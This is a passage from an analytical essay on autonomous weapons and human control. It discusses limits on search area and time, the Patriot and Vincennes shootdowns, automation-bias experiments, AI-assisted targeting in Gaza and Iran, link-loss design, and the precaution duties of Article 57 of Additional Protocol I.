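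Limiting the number of engagements reduces the risk only modestly in ordinary traffic. If the drone can strike only once, the chance of a wrong strike on the large mission is still up to 38%, and the expected number of wrong strikes falls only from 0.48 to 0.38. The limit matters far more if the column of 200 vehicles appears, when it reduces the expected number of wrong strikes from about four to one.

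### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that traffic is steady. A refugee column breaks that assumption, and the commander may have no warning of it. A short mission over a small area is less likely to coincide with the column, but if the column does enter the area during the mission, the limits on area and time give the refugees almost no protection.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the drone mistakes every water tanker for a radar and makes no other errors. If tankers make up 2% of the traffic, the average error rate is still 2%. Near a camp without running water, however, a quarter of the 24 vehicles might be tankers, and the drone could target all six. Launching several drones would make this worse, since they all run the same software.

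Some of the example's simplifying assumptions also affect the risk. The example counts only vehicles that arrive during the mission, not those already parked in the area. It assumes that the number arriving depends on the size of the area, but real vehicles enter across its edge. Reducing a square from 4 km² to 1 km² only halves its edge, so the risk on the small mission could be nearer 3%. The drone may also see the same lorry many times. If it had an independent 2% chance of making a mistake on each of ten passes, the chance of at least one mistake about that lorry would be 18%.

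The commander may not know *p* for this place, because the testers measured it somewhere else. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, if anything, other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. The commander can at least ask the testers which objects the drone confused with radars and find out whether any of those objects are common in the area. If nobody can answer, the commander has no sound basis for choosing an area or a duration.

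### What changes after launch

The limits stay fixed during the mission, but the information they are based on gets older. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft photographs the area at 10:00. The crew launches the drone at 10:20, and it arrives at 10:50 and searches for two hours. By the end of the search, the photograph is 2 hours and 50 minutes old. Even if the order limits the search to two hours, the commander has in effect assumed that nothing important in the area will change for nearly three hours after the photograph was taken.

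It would be safer to set the deadline from the last good observation. If the commander thinks a photograph taken at 10:00 will be reliable for ninety minutes, the drone must stop searching at 11:30, even if a delayed launch leaves it little time. A drone without a communications link cannot be told that a village has begun to evacuate, so a time limit is the only protection against outdated information.

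The boundary can also fail, because the drone relies on its own estimate of its position to stay inside it. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals could lead it over a town while its log shows that it never left the coast. A commander who expects such interference needs a drone that checks its position in a second way and disarms if the two results differ.

An investigator who has the mission order can check whether its limits did any work. They were probably only nominal if:

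- The area and duration match the drone's maximum range and endurance.
- Every order contains the same limits, whatever the place or the hour.
- Nobody counted the civilian traffic, or the count comes from another season or time of day.
- The target type is something civilians also use, such as "trucks".
- The limit on engagements applies to each drone, and nothing limits the number of drones.
- The order does not record the age of the information behind it.
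- The crew sent another drone into the same area without taking a new look.
- The drone goes on searching after it has lost its position.
- The commander cannot name anything that would have led to a smaller area or a cancelled mission.

### The objection that tight limits defeat the purpose

A commander who knew which square kilometre a radar would be in for the next 15 minutes could often destroy it with an ordinary guided missile. The drone is useful because the radar moves and nobody knows where it is. If planners have no idea where to look, reducing the search to a thirty-second of its area and time reduces the chance of finding the radar about as much as it reduces the danger to civilians. An enemy who learns the limits can also park radars just outside them.

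In *Autonomous weapons*, a summary of its 2021 recommendations, the ICRC answers that its proposed limits are in line with current military practice. According to its later position paper, armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and a person supervises almost all of the weapons.

Current practice is good evidence that forces can work within such limits when they defend a ship or a base against approaching threats, but weaker evidence that they can do so with a drone that must search for its target. The ICRC itself reports that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where and against what they use these weapons, so the appeal to current practice grows weaker each year.

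A better reply is that the limits need to be tight only where there are civilians. On the empty coast in the table, the drone can search 400 km² for six hours at the same risk as 4 km² for two hours in ordinary traffic. Commanders also have their own reasons to want limits. Software that mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar may also mistake a friendly lorry for one, and a drone that hits either has wasted its warhead. Boulanin and colleagues therefore treat predictable effects as necessary for operations to be safe and efficient, as well as lawful.

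The objection still largely holds for a mobile radar that hides near busy roads. In that case, the commander can accept a much smaller search area, choose another weapon, or keep a link so that a person can check what the drone has found. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the flight to the target area may need less supervision than the search, when the weapon is armed. But the link must work over the search area, where an enemy protecting its radars has good reason to jam it.

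## Approving, supervising and stopping a weapon in operation

If the radar-hunting drone keeps its link, an operator can look at what it has found before it strikes. This gives the operator real-time control only if the picture shows the target and its surroundings, the operator has time to think and the authority to refuse, and a stop command takes effect soon enough.

### What the operator needs

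The link has to carry pictures to the operator and commands to the drone. If jamming blocks only the commands, the operator can watch the drone hit a bus but can't prevent it. If it blocks only the pictures, the operator can still stop the drone but has to guess whether to do so.

A camera that zooms in on a radar may leave out the clinic next to it, so the picture has to be wide enough to show both. The operator also needs some information that doesn't come from the drone's software. If the screen shows only a blurred shape in a box marked "radar", the operator can't check the label without something like a recent photograph of the site, which might reveal a mistake.

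Operators' authority to refuse depends on habit as well as rules. Operators who must write a report after every refusal but never after an approval will seldom refuse, even if the manual allows it.

The stop command has to arrive while the drone can still turn away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone starts its dive 2 km from the target at 50 metres per second, so it will hit in 40 seconds. The video reaches the operator one second late, the operator takes 12 seconds to recognise that the target is a water tanker, the command takes another second to arrive, and the drone needs 4 seconds to pull out. Stopping the attack therefore takes 18 seconds, which leaves 22 to spare. If the drone starts its dive from 800 metres, it hits after 16 seconds, and the same operator would be too late to stop it.

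### A time budget for defending a ship

In another example with invented numbers, a ship's radar detects a missile 12 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, which leaves 40 seconds before impact. The defence system needs 15 seconds to track the missile, and interception must start 10 seconds before impact. The crew therefore has 15 seconds to decide. If five missiles arrive together and one person must judge each in turn, that person has 3 seconds per missile.

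For a missile detected at distance *d* and flying at speed *v*, the time left for people is:

*t* = *d*/*v* − tracking time − interception time

| Attack | Time to impact | Time left for people | Per missile, if five arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 12 km | 40 s | 15 s | 3 s |
| 300 m/s, detected at 9 km | 30 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| 300 m/s, detected at 24 km | 80 s | 55 s | 11 s |
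| 600 m/s, detected at 12 km | 20 s | None | None |

In three seconds, the crew can press a button but can hardly consider whether one of the five objects might be an airliner. They can gain time by treating the five as one group, which gives them 15 seconds for a single decision. They can also do some of the thinking beforehand by keeping friendly aircraft to agreed corridors and finding out which airliners are due.

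A crew short of time may also prefer supervising the weapon to approving each shot, because a missile could hit the ship while the operator hesitates to approve. But if the operator hesitates to stop a supervised weapon, it may kill the people on an airliner.

In missile defence, the operator has little time to decide because the incoming missile sets the deadline. A drone that has found a parked radar can usually circle while its operator studies the picture, though for how long depends on its fuel and on the chance that the radar will move. The argument from speed is therefore strong for missile defence and much weaker for a drone attacking a stationary target.

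### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, lets operators either approve engagements or supervise them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The fullest account of how crews used these powers is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years.

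Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, among ordinary aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because semi-automatic operation was too slow, and the experience led the Army to trust it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this trust.

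During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait destroyed the first, a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's faulty identification transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*.

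Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. A missile was launched at the false track, and its seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18.

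An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and he doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. In both shootdowns, the crews could have stopped the engagement but saw little reason on their screens to do so, and Hawley says they did what the Army had trained them to do.

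The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But the board criticised the identification equipment, the weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic operating protocol under which operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in the thirty days when Patriot faced those nine missiles, the coalition flew some 41,000 aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

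Such a ratio can make even a very accurate system dangerous. If software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the alarms would be false, though an operator might have gone weeks without seeing a false alarm.

In the email that led to Hawley's investigation, a general described the crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring because they can't stay alert while nothing happens and then immediately understand a complicated situation. American rules already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly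 trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question what the system reported. Hawley found that it had not lengthened training much, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software. The Air Force had gone further during the war by requiring Patriot units, after the second shootdown, to get its specific authorisation for every engagement, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively stopped Patriot from being used. No more missiles came, so it is unknown how much harm the rule would have done.

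### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the engagement himself, after regarding the aircraft as a possible threat for nearly four minutes. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told him it was descending towards the ship.

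Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's correct output. In their account, Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. That may put too much of the blame on the crew, because a correct reading helps the captain only if he can take it in under pressure. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, but it also recommended better displays, because the large screens did not show altitude. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) counts both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns among accidents that flaws in software development and procurement contributed to.

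The Patriot crews accepted a false classification, while the crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data. Teaching crews to distrust machines would therefore not have prevented both disasters. An operator needs some way to check whether the system is right, such as a second sensor or a radio call to the aircraft. The Vincennes did send radio warnings, but the airliner did not answer them.

### Experiments on automation bias

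*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and either 7 or 10 seconds for each.

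In most rounds, the participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With advice from the algorithm, the likelihood of a change was about 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

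However, the participants did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers over five practice rounds with two possible answers each. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. These switching rates also include changes after both good and bad advice, so they show who defers to a machine but not how often deference causes a mistake.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, including rounds where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that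 the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This suggests that test results from earlier in a weapon's life can improve an operator's decisions if the operator is told about them. Military training may not explain the difference between the groups, because the cadets had volunteered, took part three years after the public, and were far better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%.

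The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but that figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and the algorithm gave advice in 44% of all rounds, which suggests about 519 easier rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, nearly all of the estimated total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

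Studies from other fields also suggest that expertise reduces automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work, and in the few that found bias among such experts, it was much weaker.

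More reliable machines may make the problem worse, though. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The West Point experiment could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, which are the most important kind of failure for a supervisor with a stop switch. The experiment also took only twelve minutes, so it reveals little about how someone would perform in the sixth hour of a night shift.

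### Approving targets that software suggests

Armed forces already use software that recommends targets for people to approve. People still decide on each strike, so the software isn't an autonomous weapon, but its use shows how approval can become less careful when a machine supplies targets faster than people can check them.

#### Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the outlets they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

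Israel's use of Lavender and of Gospel, another system that helps to generate targets, is well established, but the reported 20-second approvals are not. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post report from December 2024, consider the accounts of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. If they are right, the commanders' low standard of proof was a bigger problem than operators' haste, and giving each operator ten more minutes might have changed little.

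#### Iran

The pace of the American campaign against Iran in 2026 is better documented. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Palantir built the main system, Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes a Central Command spokesman as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

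A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because many people worked at once and had settled some targets before the war began. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit had already used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Replacing analysts with software also leaves fewer people who might spot a mistake.

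On the first day of the war, 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed a series of smaller failures: old intelligence, too little time to finalise targets, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI.

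The school struck in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017 and a football field the following year. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a different system from the main targeting database, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

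Zee News and Free Press Journal both relay a Bloomberg investigation, so the detailed accounts rest on the same anonymous officials. By late September the Pentagon had not released its report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The pace of the campaign and the use of AI to speed it up are confirmed, but the public can't yet check how much AI contributed to this strike or how long anyone spent on the target.

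A stop switch would probably not have saved the school. Some Tomahawks can be given a new target in flight, but operators would redirect one only if they knew something was wrong. The people approving the strike needed a recent picture of the site and someone with time to look at it.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. If so, commanders could slow the flow of targets enough for their staff to check them.

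### Whether more time and training would help

Supporters of real-time control can acknowledge all these failures and still want a person to approve or supervise each weapon. They can argue that poor approval is a reason to give operators more time, better information and better training, and that removing the operator would also remove the last chance to catch a mistake.

This is convincing for Minab, where the evidence had existed for years and the deadline came from an American order. A reviewer with an hour and a recent satellite image could well have recognised a school. The results from West Point and the studies of experts also give some reason to think training works. Hawley recommends teaching crews that the system makes mistakes and giving them difficult cases instead of drills they can learn by rote.

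People have also prevented errors by refusing to act. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, saw an alarm showing five American nuclear missiles on their way. He reported it as false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Sunlight on clouds had apparently caused the satellites to register launches. In March 2011, according to the Ministry of Defence, British Tornado crews on their way to attack a target in Libya turned back without firing after new information indicated civilians in the area.

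In both cases, people used information that the machine did not have. But Petrov was judging a warning and the Tornado crews had not yet released a weapon, so neither case involved stopping an autonomous weapon during an engagement. Successes of that kind are hard to document because armed forces hold inquiries into accidents, such as a Patriot destroying a Tornado, but seldom into a crew's decision to hold fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 but does not say what averted them.

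However, training can't give the ship's crew more than 3 seconds per missile, and Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising a nearly autonomous system. He still supports such systems where large numbers of ballistic missiles could overwhelm human operators.

Stopping a weapon can also be a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system would engage nine real missiles and four friendly aircraft. An operator who stops half of the wrong engagements and one in ten of the right ones would, on average, save two aircraft and let through 0.9 missiles. That is a good exchange if the missiles are heading for an empty airfield, but perhaps not if they are heading for a city.

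When there are only seconds to decide, a person can do more by controlling the weapon's mode than by judging each shot. The ship's captain could keep the gun in manual mode while airliners are passing and switch to automatic only when an attack seems likely. Given the F-18 shootdown, designers should make sure that anyone using such a switch knows whether it will make the weapon fire.

### When the link fails

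An enemy can cut a remote weapon's link by jamming it with radio noise, as often happens to drone crews in Ukraine. Hills, distance or damaged equipment can also cut the link. Jamming may also slow the link without cutting it. If the video arrives eight seconds late, the operator of the diving drone needs 25 seconds to stop it instead of 18, and may not realise that the video is delayed.

Designers and commanders have to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the communications link fails, because operators cannot send it new instructions once the link is lost. Even a weapon under real-time control therefore depends on a decision made earlier in its lifecycle.

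| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abort: disarm, crash or self-destruct | Nobody near the target is at risk from an unsupervised attack | The force loses the weapon and the mission, the wreck may land on someone, and the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer |
| Return to base | The force may recover the weapon | The weapon needs navigation that the enemy may also be jamming, carries a live warhead over friendly troops, and may lead the enemy to the launch site |
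| Circle and wait | The operator may regain control | The weapon uses fuel, is exposed to enemy fire, and eventually has to do one of the other things |
| Continue the attack | The mission may succeed despite the jamming | Nobody can correct a mistake, and only the limits set before launch protect civilians |

The design of the stop command determines whether jamming lets an attack continue or ends it. If the drone attacks unless it receives an order to stop, a jammer can block the order and the attack goes ahead. Designers can instead make the drone attack only while it keeps receiving permission. If each permission lasts five seconds, the drone breaks off its attack within five seconds of losing the link, provided it still has room to pull out. This protects civilians much better, but it also lets the enemy protect the radar by jamming the link.

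A compromise is to let a weapon that loses communications continue only against targets that an authorised operator has already selected. The 2012 version of US Directive 3000.09 required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

Under that rule, a drone that loses its link while searching must not attack anything new, but it may finish a strike that its operator has approved. An approval goes out of date as the scene around the target changes, so it should expire after a time that depends on how quickly people and vehicles move there.

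## Whether a decision made in advance can govern an attack

A decision made before take-off goes out of date in the same way, yet anyone who defends launching the radar-hunting drone without a link has to argue that the decision can still govern a strike an hour later. Defenders usually begin with older weapons.

### The comparison with older weapons

A shell flies for perhaps a minute, and the gunner can't call it back. A Tomahawk cruise missile flying 1,000 km at about 880 km/h takes some 68 minutes, nearly as long as the drone in the opening example took to find its radar. Governments don't regard these weapons as out of control. Some argue that if a person controls a cruise missile by choosing its target beforehand, a person can also control an autonomous weapon by choosing its type of target and where and when it operates.

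Some older weapons resemble the drone more closely. A homing torpedo follows the noise of a ship and may hit a different ship from the one the crew aimed at. The American CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979, was moored in place and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, accepts that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences are precursors of the weapons he wants to ban. But mines are an awkward precedent for defending the drone, because states have restricted some kinds of mine and most states have banned others.

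In their 2013 article *Out of the Loop*, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, though using them in some settings would be. People stay involved because they program the weapon and decide whether, when and where to launch it. People could also set in advance how much doubt about a target should stop the weapon and how much civilian harm it may risk. The Pentagon's law of war manual similarly states that the law places duties on people and does not require a weapon to make legal determinations.

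That is right about who has the duties, but it doesn't establish when those people have met them. A commander who is the only person bound by the law can still break it by launching an attack too early or with too little information.

In a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied military targeting, described an air strike in which other people had selected the target, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen the bomb before the pilots took off. Pilots dropping satellite-guided bombs through cloud may never see what they hit. Ekelhof concluded that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process, and that it is a mistake to look for it only in the last person to touch the weapon.

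Her account counters the idea that a pilot always makes the important decision. It gives less support to using the drone, because somebody in the process she describes had picked out the building. If everyone involved in the drone's use has worked only from a description of a radar, nobody has examined the place it will strike, however many people took part. People can also repeat one error at every step of a long process, as those who approved the strike at Minab appear to have done with an old record of the site.

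### The precautions in Article 57

The main legal argument against relying on an advance decision comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). A talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) divides the article into seven duties, which the table applies to the drone that hunts one type of radar without a link.

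| Duty | What planners can settle before launch |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Part of it, because the duty continues throughout the operation |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | The type of target, but not the particular radar |
| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | All of it, including whether to use a weapon without a link |
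| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Nothing, unless the drone can compare radars before it strikes |
| Refrain from launching a disproportionate attack | A forecast of the harm and the advantage |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful | The conditions under which the drone aborts by itself |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | All of it, though a warning may also make the radar move |

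The duty to choose among targets gets little attention in the debate, but it is hard to meet with a weapon that attacks the first match it finds. If one radar stands in a field and another beside a school, a pilot who sees both can attack the one in the field, but a drone of this kind attacks whichever comes first on its route.

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not specify who must cancel one. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the duty to cancel applies to planners and, above all, to the people carrying out the attack. A pilot who arrives to find a market around the target has to turn back, but an autonomous drone has no pilot to make that decision when it arrives.

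#### To whom it must become apparent

The drafters can hardly have intended to let an army escape the duty to cancel by buying weapons that report nothing. Yet an army could do so if nothing became apparent until a person learned it. The commander of a drone without a link would then never breach the duty, because no news of the market would reach the command post.

One could also take into account what the drone's own sensors detect. Designers could make the drone turn away if its camera detects a bus beside the radar, and the limits that Schmitt and Thurnher suggest would work this way. This is worth doing, but it protects civilians only against dangers that the engineers foresaw and the software recognises.

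A third reading fits the rest of the article better, because it connects the duty to cancel with the choice of weapon. A commander who launches a weapon nobody can stop has chosen a means of attack, and must take feasible precautions in making that choice. If the facts are likely to change during the flight, and another available weapon would let somebody respond, the commander needs a good reason to choose the one that can't be stopped.

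Artillery passes this test more easily than people tend to assume. A battery that fires sixty rounds over ten minutes can stop after any of them if an observer sees civilians. Only the shells already in the air are beyond control, whereas the drone is beyond control for its entire two-hour search.

Some lawyers deny that the precautions in Article 57 require human judgment, and the parties to the CCW have never agreed that they do. But a government that takes this view still has to show that someone or something took the precautions, and software that only recognises radars can't weigh the military advantage of destroying a radar against the expected harm to a clinic.

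#### What "feasible" allows

When Canada ratified the Protocol in 1990, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other states made similar declarations. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's legal casebook, lists considerations including the urgency of destroying the target, the proximity of civilians, the safety of the attacker's forces and the availability of alternatives.

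A commander whose link to a drone fails because of jamming may be unable to do more, and the law doesn't demand the impossible. It is harder to excuse a commander who had a drone with a working link available but sent one without a link because it was cheaper. It is also hard to apply Article 57 to officials who bought only drones without links, since lawyers generally judge feasibility by the means a force has and don't read the article as a duty to buy better ones. A procurement decision can therefore reduce the precautions that count as feasible in every later attack.

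The level of certainty a commander needs also varies. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common idea of one fixed threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". For example, programming a drone to strike when an object matches its target profile by 90% might be cautious enough on an empty coast but reckless in a town, so a single setting can't be right for both.

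Whatever the level, the attacker has to keep the assessment current. According to *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground.

#### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I. In January 1987 President Reagan told the Senate that he would not submit it for approval, calling it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". All four states are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

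The ICRC casebook matches Article 57 to rules 15 to 21 of the organisation's 2005 study of customary law, but the two differ on when an attack must be stopped. Under the treaty, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once its unlawfulness becomes apparent. Under customary rule 19, each party must do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend it. A state outside the Protocol therefore has a somewhat better argument that it had no further duty after launching a drone it could not contact. It would still have to defend choosing that drone, because customary law also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons.

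The United States has criticised the study's methods but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening day of the GGE's last session, Türkiye urged caution before treating the "must" sentences in the draft on autonomous weapons as settled custom, and doubted that enough state practice supported most of the obligations under discussion. Its remarks concerned that draft, so they are not evidence that it rejects the older duty to verify a target.

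### One attack or many

Lawyers on both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about the drone, because the precautions apply to each attack and the Protocol gives very little guidance on where an attack begins and ends. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but sets no maximum duration or area.

The dispute depends almost entirely on what counts as one attack. If a six-hour search over 400 square kilometres is a single attack, the commander can verify, weigh and decide once, before take-off. If each strike is a separate attack, someone must verify each target before it is struck, which is seldom possible without a communications link when the drone finds its own targets.

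Treating many strikes as one attack also distorts the proportionality assessment. Suppose a group of drones attacks the twenty radars of an air-defence network. Nineteen have no civilians nearby, but the last is beside a clinic, and striking it is expected to kill ten civilians. A commander might accept those deaths in exchange for destroying the whole network, even though the strike that causes them destroys only one radar.

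Article 51 of the Protocol sets one limit on how broadly a commander can define a target. A bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separated military objectives in a town or village as one. A commander can't call a whole city the target just because there are tanks in six of its streets. The rule applies to places with concentrations of civilians, so it restricts commanders less in open country.

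The requirement that an attack be directed at a specific military objective limits advance decisions more. The ICRC raised it on the opening day and asked for the wording "group of specific targets" in paragraph 25, because otherwise "tanks in general" might count as a group that people had chosen. Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Pakistan argued that military planners usually identify groups by their characteristics, so an exception for groups could exempt most of what the rule is meant to cover. It asked for the record to state that a group defined only by characteristics is not a specific one.

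The ICRC's 1987 commentary reports a general feeling that an attack occurs whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person, which may be months after anyone last touched the mine. If the same holds for the drone, launching it is only preparation, and the attack starts when the drone turns towards something.

Ordinary military language supports the same conclusion. A pilot who patrols for an afternoon and destroys three radars, found an hour apart, has made three attacks. It would be odd to count them as one attack because software had replaced the pilot. But nobody asks a gunner to make a new legal assessment for every shell in a short barrage against one position.

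The barrage is one attack and the pilot's three strikes are separate attacks because the gunner acts on a single assessment of one place, while the pilot has to look again each time. A sensible test would treat strikes as one attack only while a single assessment of the target and its surroundings still covers all of them. No treaty contains this test, but it would stop a government from defining "attack" so broadly that one approval covered a week of strikes. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for a CCW expert meeting in 2016, had the same worry and wanted to keep human judgment at the level of individual tactical attacks.

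### Whether a person must decide on each death

Even if an advance decision is lawful, it might not be morally adequate for killing someone. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, proposed basing a treaty on the principle that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives "in each and every use of force". He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should, and under his principle even a machine with a perfect record should not.

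Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, brought the argument to the United Nations in 2013 in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He asked whether using autonomous weapons against anyone, including enemy fighters, was acceptable in principle. He treated this as the "overriding consideration", according to a summary by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2013), because if the answer was no, technical competence could not make the weapons acceptable. He told the Human Rights Council that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation and that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*).

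The Catholic Church has taken the same position. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, published in May 2026, that lethal decisions must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). At the GGE that August, the Holy See's delegate quoted the pope's view that moral judgment can't be reduced to calculation, because it involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. Common Dreams reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar appeal in November.

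#### The reply from artillery

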